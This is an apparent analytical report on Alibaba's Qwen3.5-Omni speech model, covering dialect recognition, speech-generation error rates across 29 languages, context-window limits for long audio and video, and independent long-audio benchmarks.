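The most recent average for many dialects comes from Fun-ASR-Realtime, Alibaba's recogniser for live speech. IT之家's *阿里升级Fun-ASR-Realtime语音识别模型，支持30种语言+16种方言* (2026), a news report on the July upgrade, gives Alibaba's figure of 88.62% average character accuracy on 16 dialects from eight dialect regions, an error rate of roughly 11.4%. Alibaba says the model beat products from ByteDance's cloud service and Tencent in 12 of the 16. This error rate can't be compared with the 3.46% for Plus on KeSpeech, because KeSpeech contains only Mandarin and most of it is standard. 叶 (2026), in *阿里升级语音实时识别大模型Fun-ASR-Realtime*, reports that the model also subtitled a 100-hour live broadcast, producing 1.32 million characters, but gives no error rate for it.

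### Why a dedicated recogniser may list fewer dialects

Alibaba's specialised models list 16 or 22 dialects while the general one, Qwen3.5-Omni, lists 39, partly because Alibaba counts dialects differently for different models. *Fun-ASR realtime Python SDK*, the documentation for an earlier version of Fun-ASR-Realtime, names seven dialect groups besides Mandarin and lists regional Mandarin accents separately. In Qwen3.5-Omni's list, dialects and accents are not separated.

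The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* describes an internal test with a shorter but more demanding list of 16 dialects, at least nine of which are outside Mandarin. Three of the 16, those of Ningbo, Suzhou and Qingdao, aren't on Qwen3.5-Omni's list. Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR officially supports the same number of dialects as the test covers, so Alibaba may list a dialect for that model only once it has a test for it.

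The test of 16 dialects uses two standards for a correct transcript. For seven dialects, including Cantonese and those of Sichuan and Henan, the model has to transcribe the words as spoken. For the other nine, including Shanghainese, Wenzhou speech and Hakka, it has to translate them into Mandarin. The newer model in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* lets users choose between the two. Wrong words matter more in a transcript that a customer has ordered than in a chat with Qwen3.5-Omni, where getting the gist may be enough.

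Training data also limits dialect recognition. Standard Mandarin dominates the data used to train *Dolphin-CN-Dialect*, so its developers had to sample the rarer dialects more often for the model to learn them adequately. A company must do such extra work for every dialect it promises to transcribe accurately, while a general model may learn some of a dialect from its much broader training.

Some dedicated speech recognisers list many more dialects. The Chinese speech company iFlytek lists 202 for its Spark-ASR-2.0, according to *口语转录，一步到位！全国产算力语音识别模型，听得懂上下文了* (2026), by the news outlet 智东西. The outlet tried the model on one of them, the Henan dialect, which is a form of Mandarin.

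## Speech generation tests in 29 languages

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives speech generation scores for Plus in all 29 languages on Alibaba's output list, but none for the seven Chinese dialects or for Flash. In every test, Plus reads aloud a text the testers supply. The scores therefore measure how clearly the Talker pronounces a sentence, but not how well the model holds a conversation in each language.

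### Scoring speech with a recogniser

Hiring listeners for 29 languages is slow and expensive, so researchers usually transcribe the generated speech with a speech recogniser and use the transcript's word error rate (WER) to measure intelligibility. If the text has "ferry" and the recogniser outputs "fairy", the score doesn't show whether Plus mispronounced the word or the recogniser transcribed it wrongly.

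Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, tried to separate the two causes by running the same recognisers on human and synthetic readings of the same English sentences. In human recordings from LibriSpeech, the recogniser they studied missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones, many of them names. When two other recognisers checked every word, the apparent error rate of the synthetic speech fell by half to two thirds.

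A recogniser can also write the correct text for a sentence that was read wrongly, because it has learned which text is likely. In *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*, Luo and Wan (2026) picked 110 passages of Chinese news that are easy to misread. Listeners found that a synthetic voice misread 55 of them. In 46 of those 55, at least one recogniser still wrote the correct text. For example, the voice read the aircraft name Il-76 as "Il minus seventy-six", but the transcript had the usual name. Luo and Wan chose difficult passages, so 46 in 110 isn't a typical rate. Recognisers also differ widely. Over two synthetic voices, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct text for 40 of 97 such mistakes, and another recogniser, Paraformer, did so for only two.

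Conversely, differences in number format can make a correct reading count as an error, as in ordinary recognition tests. *MGM-Omni* (2025), a paper on another speech model, gives the example of "5%" in the text and "five percent" in the transcript.

The second measure, speaker similarity, is for voice cloning. A program trained to tell speakers apart turns the sample recording and the generated speech into two lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

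similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 would be a perfect match, but even two real recordings of the same person score well below that. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports averages of 0.750 in Chinese and 0.730 in English for such pairs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that background noise and the microphone also affect the score, and that above a certain level listeners hardly notice further gains.

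Neither measure covers naturalness or accent. A monotone voice with a strong foreign accent can get a WER of zero if the recogniser still transcribes every word correctly. Yang and colleagues warn that training a model to lower its WER can flatten its intonation. *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a report on a rival speech system, found that ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 did better than ElevenLabs v3 on most automatic measures but worse with human listeners. The Qwen team published no listener ratings of Plus's speech.

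### Cloned voices in 20 languages

The larger of the Qwen team's two multilingual tests uses a public test set from *MiniMax-Speech*, with 100 sentences in each of 24 languages. In each language, two voices cloned from Common Voice samples, one male and one female, read 50 sentences each. Paraformer transcribes the Chinese output, and Whisper-large-v3 transcribes the rest. The Qwen team reports results for 20 of the 24 languages. Greek, Romanian and Ukrainian are missing because Plus doesn't officially generate speech in them. Cantonese is also missing, although Plus officially supports it.

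| Word or character error rate (%) | Plus | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.447 | 1.906 | 0.572 |
| Italian | 0.503 | 1.543 | 1.743 |
| English | 0.631 | 2.164 | 2.339 |
| Chinese | 0.695 | 2.252 | 16.026 |
| Indonesian | 0.823 | 1.237 | 1.059 |
| Spanish | 0.862 | 1.029 | 1.084 |
| Turkish | 0.938 | 1.520 | 0.699 |
| Vietnamese | 1.143 | 0.880 | 73.415 |
| Portuguese | 1.221 | 1.877 | 1.331 |
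| Dutch | 1.238 | 1.143 | 0.803 |
| Polish | 1.427 | 1.415 | 0.766 |
| Korean | 1.458 | 1.747 | 1.865 |
| Thai | 2.170 | 2.701 | 73.936 |
| French | 2.430 | 4.099 | 5.216 |
| Arabic | 2.602 | 1.665 | 1.666 |
| Finnish | 2.784 | 4.666 | 2.964 |
| Czech | 2.929 | 3.875 | 2.108 |
| Russian | 3.182 | 4.281 | 3.878 |
| Japanese | 3.479 | 3.519 | 10.646 |
| Hindi | 6.444 | 6.962 | 5.827 |

Plus's error rate averages 1.87%, compared with 2.52% for MiniMax. Both are low enough that a listener would probably understand nearly every word in most of the 20 languages. But reporting the rates to three decimal places suggests more precision than 100 sentences can provide. If the sentences average 15 words, one word changes the rate by about 0.07 percentage points, and Plus's lead over ElevenLabs in German is roughly two words.

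Ten of these languages are new since the predecessor, and their average error rate is 2.25%. The average for the ten older languages is 1.49%, down from 1.91% in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, and the error rate fell in each of them.

Plus also has the highest speaker similarity in 15 of the 20 languages. It averages 0.785, compared with 0.763 for MiniMax and about 0.65 for ElevenLabs. MiniMax is ahead in Portuguese, Korean, Thai, Turkish and Hindi. Plus's average is above the scores *MiniMax-Speech* reports for two real recordings of the same person, so its small lead over MiniMax may not be audible.

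### The claim of 22 wins in 29 languages

The Qwen team writes that Plus has the lowest WER in 22 of 29 languages. It beats both rivals in 13 of the 20 languages in the public test set. The other nine wins come from an internal test in nine more languages, where the published results compare Plus only with human recordings.

The competitors' scores are also old. They match those in *MiniMax-Speech*, published in May 2025, ten months before Qwen3.5-Omni. The Qwen team seems to have miscopied some of them. Its table gives ElevenLabs an English error rate of 0.756%, but the original figure is 2.339%, and 0.756 is MiniMax's speaker similarity in English. The table above uses the original figures for English and for Japanese, where one digit differs. Both corrections increase Plus's lead.

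Newer systems do better in some of Plus's weaker languages. *OmniVoice* (2026), published in April, reports error rates of 1.392% in Arabic and 4.330% in Hindi on the same set. But its error rates are higher than Plus's in German, Italian and English.

### How a machine can score better than a person

The internal test uses FLEURS sentences, with GPT-4o-Transcribe as the recogniser. The table compares Plus's generated speech with the human recordings. The last column gives GPT-4o-Transcribe's error rate in the Qwen team's separate recognition test, which also uses FLEURS.

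| Error rate (%) | Plus, cloned voice | Human recordings | GPT-4o-Transcribe in the recognition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 3.142 | 4.628 | 4.1 |
| Norwegian | 3.613 | 4.442 | 5.5 |
| Danish | 3.636 | 6.403 | 6.5 |
| Swedish | 3.760 | 4.813 | 5.2 |
| Tagalog | 5.193 | 6.885 | 7.3 |
| Hebrew | 7.860 | 16.178 | 19.4 |
| Icelandic | 10.244 | 11.451 | 10.8 |
| Persian | 11.113 | 14.469 | 9.9 |
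| Urdu | 14.819 | 17.822 | 19.7 |

Plus has a lower error rate than the human readers in all nine languages, and less than half their rate in Hebrew. The human error rates, including one word in six in Hebrew, are mainly due to GPT-4o-Transcribe's mistakes on ordinary speech, since they are close to the figures in the last column in most rows. In Icelandic, GPT-4o-Transcribe gets 10.8% of the words wrong in the recognition test while Plus gets only 3.6% wrong, so most of the words that GPT-4o-Transcribe missed were evidently clear enough for another model to recognise.

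Speech recognisers can find synthetic speech easier than real recordings. Synthetic speech is clean and even and tends towards the most common pronunciation in its training data, whereas people hesitate, have regional accents, and record in echoing rooms or on poor microphones. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, recommends passing synthetic speech through a real recording channel when it remains easier to recognise than real speech. On Seed-TTS-eval, a public test in Chinese and English, Qwen's Plus and MiniMax's model both have lower error rates than the human recordings, whose rates are 1.25% in Chinese and 2.14% in English.

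Synthetic speech can have a lower error rate than human recordings, as Plus does in Hebrew, where its rate is 8.3 points lower. Some researchers nevertheless treat the human rate as a floor. *SEAM* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis for languages with little data, reports a character error rate of 7.68% for its Russian speech and 4.88% for human recordings, and attributes the 2.80-point difference to the synthetic voice. The same subtraction for Plus in Hebrew gives a negative number, which can't be an error rate. Borodin and colleagues more cautiously use the human rate as a diagnostic baseline.

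Recognisers also don't always make fewer errors on synthetic speech than on human recordings. *ParsVoice* (2025), which introduces a collection of Persian speech, tested a synthetic voice with several recognisers. Google's had an error rate of 10.40% on the synthetic speech and 6.53% on human recordings from FLEURS, and a version of Whisper adapted to Persian had 17.20% and 13.07%. When people transcribed the synthetic speech, the error rate was only 4.78%. Plus's 11.113% in Persian probably also overstates how much a Persian listener would mishear, though nobody has published a listening test to confirm this.

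### One preset voice in 29 languages

To test a preset voice rather than a cloned one, the Qwen team trained Plus further on recordings of one speaker in a single language, then used that voice to read the test sentences in all 29 languages. It compared the results with those of four commercial services, accessed in March 2026. Plus has the lowest error rate in ten languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Tagalog and Thai. In Chinese, its margin over MiniMax is 0.001 points.

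| Average error rate (%) | Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-Audio | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 languages of the public set | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| 9 languages of the internal set | 7.80 | 6.61 | 6.72 | 11.71 |
| All 29 | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 5.12 |

Across all 29 languages, Plus, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-Audio perform almost equally. The Qwen team counts the nine languages of the internal set among its 22 wins, but when other products are included, Plus is best in only two of them, Tagalog and Persian.

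Danish is one of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's weaker languages. Its error rate with a preset voice is 7.183%, against 2.604% for ElevenLabs, but it falls to 3.636% with a cloned voice. Norwegian follows the same pattern, with 5.576% for the preset voice and 3.613% for a cloned one. The model can evidently pronounce Danish, so the errors probably come from using a voice trained on another language. A Danish business might therefore get clearer speech by cloning a Danish speaker's voice.

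Plus's error rate in Icelandic is almost the same with either voice (10.322% and 10.244%), while Gemini's is 6.348%. The recogniser makes fewer errors on Gemini's speech, so its weakness in Icelandic doesn't fully explain Plus's score. In Urdu, by contrast, all five services have error rates of about 13% or more, which suggests that much of the error comes from the recogniser or from variant spellings.

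The fourth competitor, ElevenLabs Multilingual v2, has error rates above 100% in Thai and Hebrew and of 82.849% in Vietnamese. It doesn't officially support any of these languages. ElevenLabs' *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?* lists 29 languages for the model, but not these three or Icelandic, Norwegian, Persian or Urdu. The model's launch announcement doesn't list the three either. Although Urdu is unsupported, the model has the lowest error rate of all five services in that language, perhaps because spoken Urdu is close to Hindi, which it does support.

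In the 22 languages that Multilingual v2 supports, ElevenLabs has the lower error rate in 12 and Plus in ten. Plus still has the lower average, 2.71% against 3.29%, mainly because ElevenLabs does badly in Japanese. ElevenLabs' newer model, Eleven v3, supports 74 languages, including all seven that Multilingual v2 lacks. *Voxtral TTS*, which came out in the same month that the Qwen team collected its scores, already tested Eleven v3. On the public set, ElevenLabs was also tested in two languages that Multilingual v2 doesn't support, Thai and Vietnamese. Leaving out those two results wouldn't change Plus's 13 wins there, because Plus also beats MiniMax in Thai and loses to it in Vietnamese.

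### Cloning a voice into another language

Qwen3.5-Omni can also use a cloned voice to speak a language the voice's owner doesn't speak. The Qwen team tested this on a test set from *CosyVoice 3* (2025), a paper on an earlier Alibaba speech model. The Plus model takes a recording of someone speaking Chinese, English, Japanese or Korean and uses that voice to read a text aloud in one of the other three languages. Errors are measured by word for English and by character for the other languages.

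| Speaker's language | Reading Chinese | Reading English | Reading Japanese | Reading Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | – | 2.18 | 5.92 | 4.03 |
| English | 4.86 | – | 5.12 | 3.72 |
| Japanese | 3.55 | 2.18 | – | 5.12 |
| Korean | 0.84 | 2.51 | 2.16 | – |

The Qwen team claims the best result in 10 of the 12 directions, but its published scores show the best result in 11. The exception is a Japanese speaker's voice reading Chinese, where CosyVoice 3 has an error rate of 3.05%. The biggest gain over CosyVoice 3 is for Chinese voices reading Korean, where the error rate falls from 14.4% to 4.03%. Much of that gain came with the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, which had already reached 5.13%.

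Plus has its highest error rate when a Chinese voice reads Japanese, likely because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) reports that its model sometimes gave these characters their Chinese pronunciation in Japanese sentences. On its developers' own tests, that model had an error rate of 18.79% in Japanese and 7.98% in Korean, which has its own script.

All the competitors in this comparison are Alibaba's own models. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), on an Alibaba speech model from July, includes an outside product, MiniMax-Speech-2.8-HD, which averages about 9.1% over the 12 directions. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS averages 4.05% and Plus 3.5%, but this doesn't prove that Plus is better. The larger version of CosyVoice 3 averages 10.09% in the July paper, while CosyVoice 3 averages 5.5% in the Qwen3.5-Omni comparison, so the two teams must have used different versions or scoring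 methods.

The Qwen team gives no speaker similarity for this test, though keeping the speaker's voice is half the purpose of cross-language cloning. A model could get a low error rate by replacing that voice with a generic native one. *MiniMax-Speech* shows that a cloning method can produce clearer speech that sounds less like the speaker. When cloned Chinese voices read Czech, one method had an error rate of 2.8% and a similarity of 0.605, while another had 5.1% and 0.648.

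### No test of the seven dialects

Of the seven Chinese dialects on the output list, Cantonese would have been the easiest to test, because the public set already includes it. But the set's standard recogniser transcribes Cantonese poorly. With it, MiniMax's own model has an error rate of 34.111% and ElevenLabs 51.513%. In *OmniVoice*, using a different recogniser lowers the error rate for the same Cantonese speech from 17.709% to 2.273%. The Qwen team could also have switched recognisers, and Plus itself transcribes Cantonese well.

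A recogniser would be a poor test of generated Southern Min, since even Qwen3-ASR gets about a third of the characters wrong when people speak it. The other five entries, Sichuanese and the dialects of Beijing, Tianjin, Nanjing and Shaanxi, are forms of Mandarin. If Sichuanese were requested, speech in standard Mandarin would probably still score better than speech with a convincing Sichuan accent. Yang and colleagues make the related point that recognisers can mistake minority varieties of a language for errors in the generated speech. Judging whether Plus sounds like a local would require listeners from places such as Chengdu or Tianjin.

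### Why the model speaks fewer languages than it recognises

Alibaba lists far fewer languages for speech generation than for recognition, partly because generation needs cleaner training data. A recogniser has to handle traffic noise, bad microphones and people talking over each other, so recordings with these faults are useful for training it. A speech generator learns to reproduce its training recordings, including their faults. If a transcript leaves out a phrase, the generator learns to add words that aren't in the text. Noisy recordings caused similar problems in the Talker's early training.

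Selecting good data is harder in less common languages. *MiniMax-Speech*, which covers 32 languages, checked every transcript with two recognisers and used another kind of program to make sure that the voice stayed the same throughout each file. That works for German, but it would be hard to find even one reliable recogniser for Lingala.

Another difficulty is that written Hebrew and Persian usually leave out short vowels. A recogniser can leave them out as well, but a speech generator has to pronounce the right ones. A model's vocabulary of text tokens can also be a problem. The *dots.tts Technical Report* describes high error rates in the words spoken in some languages with little data, even though the cloned voices still resemble the original speakers. The system's developers suspect that its text vocabulary doesn't cover those languages well enough.

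Later training doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. The model in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) had an error rate of 5.41% in nine main languages and 22.36% in thirteen additional ones. Its developers then used reinforcement learning to reward intelligible speech and a close match to the speaker's voice. About two thirds of the examples were in the nine main languages. The error rate fell to 5.01% in those nine but rose slightly, to 22.53%, in the other thirteen.

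However, a lack of data can't explain every gap in Alibaba's list. In 2025, MiniMax's model generated Ukrainian speech with an error rate of 1.082% and Greek with 2.016%. Plus recognises both languages well but doesn't officially support speech generation in either. Eleven v3 also covers Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Swahili, and *OmniVoice* reports tests of generated speech in 102 languages. The Qwen team doesn't explain how it chose the 29 languages. It may have preferred to list only those in which it had checked the output, since users can often work around a flawed transcript but will quickly give up on a voice that keeps mispronouncing words.

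## How long an audio or video input can be

Alibaba says Qwen3.5-Omni can take a sound recording of more than 10 hours, or a 720p video of more than 400 seconds if the model samples one frame per second. Both limits come from the model's context window of 262,144 tokens.

### Ten hours of audio

Each audio token covers 160 milliseconds, so a second of sound takes 6.25 tokens. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds:

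36,000 × 6.25 = 225,000 tokens

Ten hours of audio takes up 86% of the window, leaving about 37,000 tokens for the prompt, the answer and the timestamps that the Qwen team inserts into long recordings. The team doesn't say how often it inserts them, but a seven-token timestamp every 30 seconds would add only 8,400 tokens over ten hours. Audio alone would fill the window after about 11 hours and 39 minutes, so the claim of more than 10 hours is arithmetically sound.

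According to Qwen's documentation, audio is billed at 7 tokens per second instead of 6.25. The difference may cover the timestamps, or Alibaba may round up. At the billed rate, 10.4 hours of audio would fill the context window, so a 10-hour recording would leave little room for anything else.

Ten hours is realistic only for short outputs, such as a summary or the answer to a question, because a long answer lowers the limit. People speak about 150 words per minute, and an English word takes roughly 1.3 tokens, so a full transcript of ten hours would need about 117,000 tokens, three times the space left. At 6.25 audio tokens and 3.25 text tokens per second, the model could transcribe at most about 7.7 hours of English in one request. In a language that needs six text tokens per second of speech, the limit would be about 5.9 hours.

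The limit for the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, follows from the same calculation. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the model was trained on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and used 12.5 tokens per second of audio.

| | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Longest training sequence | 32,768 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Audio tokens per second | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Audio that fills this length | 44 minutes | 11 hours 39 minutes |
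| Audio length claimed | 40 minutes | more than 10 hours |

The window is eight times as long and each second of audio takes half as many tokens, so sixteen times as much audio fits.

### 400 seconds of video

The context window allows about 655 tokens per second for a 400-second video. The audio takes 6.25 of them, and nearly all the rest are available for the frames.

According to Qwen's documentation, an image takes one token for every square of 32 × 32 pixels. A 720p frame is 1,280 × 720 pixels, or 40 × 22.5 squares. Qwen's sample code for estimating costs rounds this to 40 × 22, or 880 tokens. At one such frame per second, the window would fill in less than five minutes, so Alibaba's claim would be wrong.

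However, the sample code charges for only half the frames it samples. This fits an encoder that merges each pair of successive frames into one set of tokens, as earlier Qwen vision models do. A frame then costs 440 tokens on average, and a second of video with sound about 446:

400 × 446.25 = 178,500 tokens

If the model merges frames in this way, the full window would hold 587 seconds of video, and 400 seconds would fill 68% of it. "Over 400 seconds" would then be a cautious claim. The Qwen team may have wanted to leave room for the long scene-by-scene descriptions that the model can write.

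The stated limits allow 90 times as much audio as video. A 720p frame uses as many tokens as 70 seconds of sound. The number of tokens depends on the frame's size rather than its content, so five minutes of an unchanging lecture slide uses as many tokens as five minutes of football at the same resolution and frame rate.

Smaller or fewer frames allow longer videos. With f frames per second and n squares per frame (rounded to whole rows and columns, so 880 at 720p), the longest video in seconds is

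T = 262,144 / (f × n / 2 + 6.25)

where n is divided by 2 because two frames share one set of tokens. The table gives the results without any allowance for the prompt, the timestamps or the answer.

| Frame size | One frame per second | One every 5 seconds | One every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 4 minutes | 21 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1280 × 720 | 10 minutes | 46 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes |
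| 640 × 360 | 38 minutes | 2 hours 35 minutes | 4 hours 13 minutes |

An hour of 720p video fits if it is sampled at about one frame every seven seconds. The model receives the full soundtrack, so it can follow what people say, but it may miss a caption or gesture that appears only briefly.

### What the public service accepts

Customers cannot send a ten-hour file because the service has its own limits, which Alibaba Cloud still lists in its overview of the models. The *Qwen-Omni-Realtime* documentation gives another limit for live conversations.

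| | Headline figure | Limit of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded audio | more than 10 hours | 3 hours and 2 GB per file |
| Recorded video | more than 400 seconds at 720p and one frame per second | 1 hour and 2 GB per file |
| Live conversation | none | 120 minutes per session |

Three hours of audio takes 67,500 tokens, about a quarter of the context window, so the window is not the reason for the three-hour limit. The reason may be the computation required, or it may be the Talker, which the Qwen team trained with a context of only 64K tokens. At 6.25 tokens per second, that would hold 2.9 hours of audio. The Talker uses information from the user's recording, but the match may be a coincidence.

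Splitting a recording into several files might get around the three-hour limit. A request can include up to 2,048 audio files by web link, so a customer could try sending ten hours as four files. Qwen's documentation gives three hours both as a limit per file and as a general input limit for the series. It isn't clear whether the general limit applies to all files together, but one test request would show whether it does.

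The service accepts videos of up to an hour, nine times the headline length, but an hour at 720p and one frame per second would not fit in the context window. The service must therefore reduce the frame rate, the resolution or both, and Qwen's documentation is inconsistent about how. It recommends frames of 921,600 to 2,073,600 pixels (720p to 1080p) for extracting content from videos of up to an hour. But the sample code takes at most 128 frames from any video, or one every 28 seconds in an hour-long video, and shrinks a 720p frame to 672 × 384 pixels. The frames for the hour would then use about 16,000 tokens, fewer than the 25,200 billed for the audio.

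The code gives the same caps for the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash, so someone may have copied them without updating them. If they do apply to Qwen3.5-Omni, an hour-long video fits easily, but the model processes very little of it. Customers can check the token count the service returns with each answer.

A file can also reach the size limit before the length limit. To fit in 2 GB, an hour of video must average no more than about 4.4 megabits per second, which is less than many phones use when recording, so customers may need to compress a video first. Audio rarely has this problem, since even three hours of uncompressed CD-quality stereo takes up 1.9 GB.

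Alibaba recommends much shorter inputs for detailed work. In the Japanese edition of Alibaba Cloud's documentation, it suggests up to 60 minutes of audio for a quick review, but no more than two minutes for a structured description and one minute for a detailed analysis of several speakers. It advises customers to cut longer recordings into segments first. The three-hour limit is therefore mainly useful for summaries and searches.

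### How the model handles long inputs

A model needs training on long examples to use a long window well. During the general stage of pretraining, the Qwen team used sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which hold about 87 minutes of audio at the new token rate. In the last stage, the team raised the maximum to 262,144 tokens and increased the share of long audio and video. It reports significant improvements on long inputs but gives no figures, and it doesn't say how many of the training recordings came close to ten hours.

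The team also changed how the model keeps track of time. Its predecessor gave every piece of input a position number that increased by one every 80 milliseconds. The numbers for two frames a second apart differed by 12 or 13, and after an hour they reached 45,000. The Qwen team found that these large, widely spaced numbers made it harder for the model to connect distant parts of a video. Learning them also required training videos spread evenly over many frame rates, which were expensive to prepare.

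Qwen3.5-Omni still uses position numbers, now in steps of 160 milliseconds, but it also receives the time as ordinary text. The time in seconds appears before each piece of video and at random intervals in audio. The model has already learned from text that 7,205 comes shortly after 7,200, even if its training included few two-hour videos.

The third change reduces computation. An ordinary attention layer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons. That is 450 million for the predecessor's 40 minutes of audio and 25 billion for ten hours, or 56 times as many comparisons for 15 times as much audio. The layer also has to keep information about every token in memory.

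Some layers of Qwen3.5-Omni use a Gated Delta Net instead, which keeps a single table of numbers, M, that never grows. Each token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. The layer first lets the old content fade, then corrects the entry for that key:

M′ = α × M

M(new) = M′ + β × (v − M′k)kᵀ

Here α and β are usually between 0 and 1. The product M′k is what the table currently returns for the key, and the difference between it and v is the error, or delta. A low α makes the layer forget faster, and a high β makes it correct more of the error. Each token takes the same amount of work, so twice as much audio takes twice as long to process, rather than four times as long.

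The disadvantage is that a table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a ten-hour recording. New content gradually overwrites old content, so a passing remark from the second hour may be gone by the ninth. The model combines these layers with ordinary attention layers, which can still look up individual earlier tokens. This keeps the computation for long inputs manageable, but tests are needed to establish how reliably the model finds such a remark.

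### Tests on long text and video

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* includes no test on audio lasting hours. The closest tests are two on long documents, AA-LCR and LongBench v2, and two on long videos, LVBench and MLVU. The Qwen team compares the results with those of Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, a related model that handles text and images but not sound. The figures in the last column come from the report on Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor.

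| Score (higher is better) | Plus | Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (text) | 57.0 | 46.0 | 62.0 | – |
| LongBench v2 (text) | 59.6 | 46.4 | 60.2 | – |
| LVBench (video) | 71.2 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 50.2 |
| MLVU (video) | 86.8 | 81.9 | 85.1 | 75.2 |

Plus scores almost the same as its sibling model on LongBench v2 and five points lower on AA-LCR. Learning to handle sound may have slightly weakened its reasoning over long documents, but AA-LCR has only 100 questions, so five points is a difference of about five questions. Flash scores more than ten points below Plus on both text tests, so it uses the same context window less effectively.

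The predecessor's developers attributed its weak results on long videos to its short context and its difficulty with positions beyond those it had trained on. Qwen3.5-Omni addresses both problems and scores 68.6 on LVBench, 21 points higher than its predecessor. The sibling model that doesn't handle sound gets the same score, so much of the gain probably comes from the stronger base model.

None of this shows how well the model follows a long recording. Audio, unlike a document, requires the model to recognise the words, tell the speakers apart and track who said what.

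### Tests on long audio

Researchers have since tested Plus on longer recordings. The broadest of these tests is *MuLA-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 5,038 questions about 1,769 recordings, each 20 minutes to three hours long, in 16 languages. Seven of the eight authors have an Alibaba affiliation, so the test is not independent, though its results are not favorable to the company's model.

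| Correct answers (%) | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 60.9 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 73.4 |
| About speech | 66.8 | 52.5 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| About other sounds, such as laughter or music | 42.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 55.3 |
| Finding late or widely separated information | 80.2 | 65.5 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Times and order of events | 40.6 | 27.7 | 39.6 | 66.7 |

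Plus is good at finding information but much worse at identifying when something happened. Some of the time questions require an answer within three seconds of the correct moment, which is strict for a recording of an hour or more. Plus does better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on these exact times but worse on the order of events. The written timestamps may have helped Plus with exact times, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, is far ahead of both on time questions overall.

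The 80.2% score for finding information is little evidence of how well the model can find something in the ninth hour of a ten-hour file. Half of the recordings are shorter than 37 minutes. For questions about speech, "late" means at least ten minutes into the recording, and "widely separated" means at least ten minutes apart.

Yang and colleagues also pooled the answers of eight models, including Plus and Flash, by how far into the recording the relevant passage began. Accuracy on finding information stayed between 64% and 70% for passages in the first two hours, then dropped to 49% for later ones. Accuracy on time questions fell from 44% in the first ten minutes to 23% in the second hour and 15% beyond two hours. Only 47 questions concern passages beyond two hours, so the 49% and 15% figures are rough. All these figures are averages over models of very different quality, and Plus alone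 may decline less.

Results are more favourable on a test from another Alibaba laboratory. *VoiceGiraffe* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 123 English and Chinese recordings averaging 55 minutes, including podcasts, television dramas and sports commentary. Plus was the only model to beat the human reference score when given a whole recording at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 46.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly from whole recordings, but 72.6% from descriptions of short clips. Cutting a recording into pieces can therefore greatly improve a model's answers, even when the whole recording fits within its input limit.

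Qwen3.5-Omni may have had an advantage in this test because Ye and colleagues used it to write the overall description of each recording, from which Gemini then produced questions. Events that Qwen3.5-Omni missed were less likely to appear in the questions. People checked the questions afterwards, but this could not make up for questions that were never written.

A third test, *LongAudioSpan* (2026), reports three groups of results for recordings in English and Chinese. Plus averages 74.6, 50.8 and 29.0, compared with 72.3, 49.4 and 20.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Plus in the second group, with 54.6. Alibaba has since adopted the test in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), its report on the successor, which lists it among three tests of long-audio reasoning and includes Plus in the comparison.

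The longest recordings are three hours in *MuLA-Bench* and two hours in *VoiceGiraffe*, far short of the ten hours claimed. Smaller languages are also poorly covered, since *MuLA-Bench* includes only 16 languages and so omits at least 58 of the 74 on Alibaba's recognition list. A user with a three-hour interview in Swahili or Malayalam would have to estimate accuracy from a high error rate on short read sentences and from long-audio results mostly in other languages. Testing the model on a recording they already know would be a better guide.

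## Independent tests and comparison with other speech systems

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of Qwen3.5-Omni's transcription outside the Qwen team's own reports. It is only partly independent because ten of its 38 authors have an Alibaba affiliation, although most of the 38 work at universities and research institutes.

### Transcribing YouTube conversations

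Tu and colleagues collected YouTube videos of spontaneous speech, excluding reading and narration, and paid a professional company to transcribe them. The test has 20 hours for each of 14 languages or regional forms: Japanese, Korean, five Southeast Asian languages and the Arabic of seven countries. It also has 10 hours for each of six English accents and six Chinese dialect groups. Most of the videos were less than a year old, so they are less likely than FLEURS to be in a model's training data.

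The table shows simple averages of the published error rates for some of the systems. Japanese, Korean and the Chinese dialects are scored by character and the rest by word.

| Average error rate (%) | Seven Asian languages | Arabic of seven countries | Six English accents | Six Chinese dialect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 19.8 | 32.8 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Fun-ASR-Realtime (Alibaba) | 17.1 | 55.1 | 14.4 | 22.8 |
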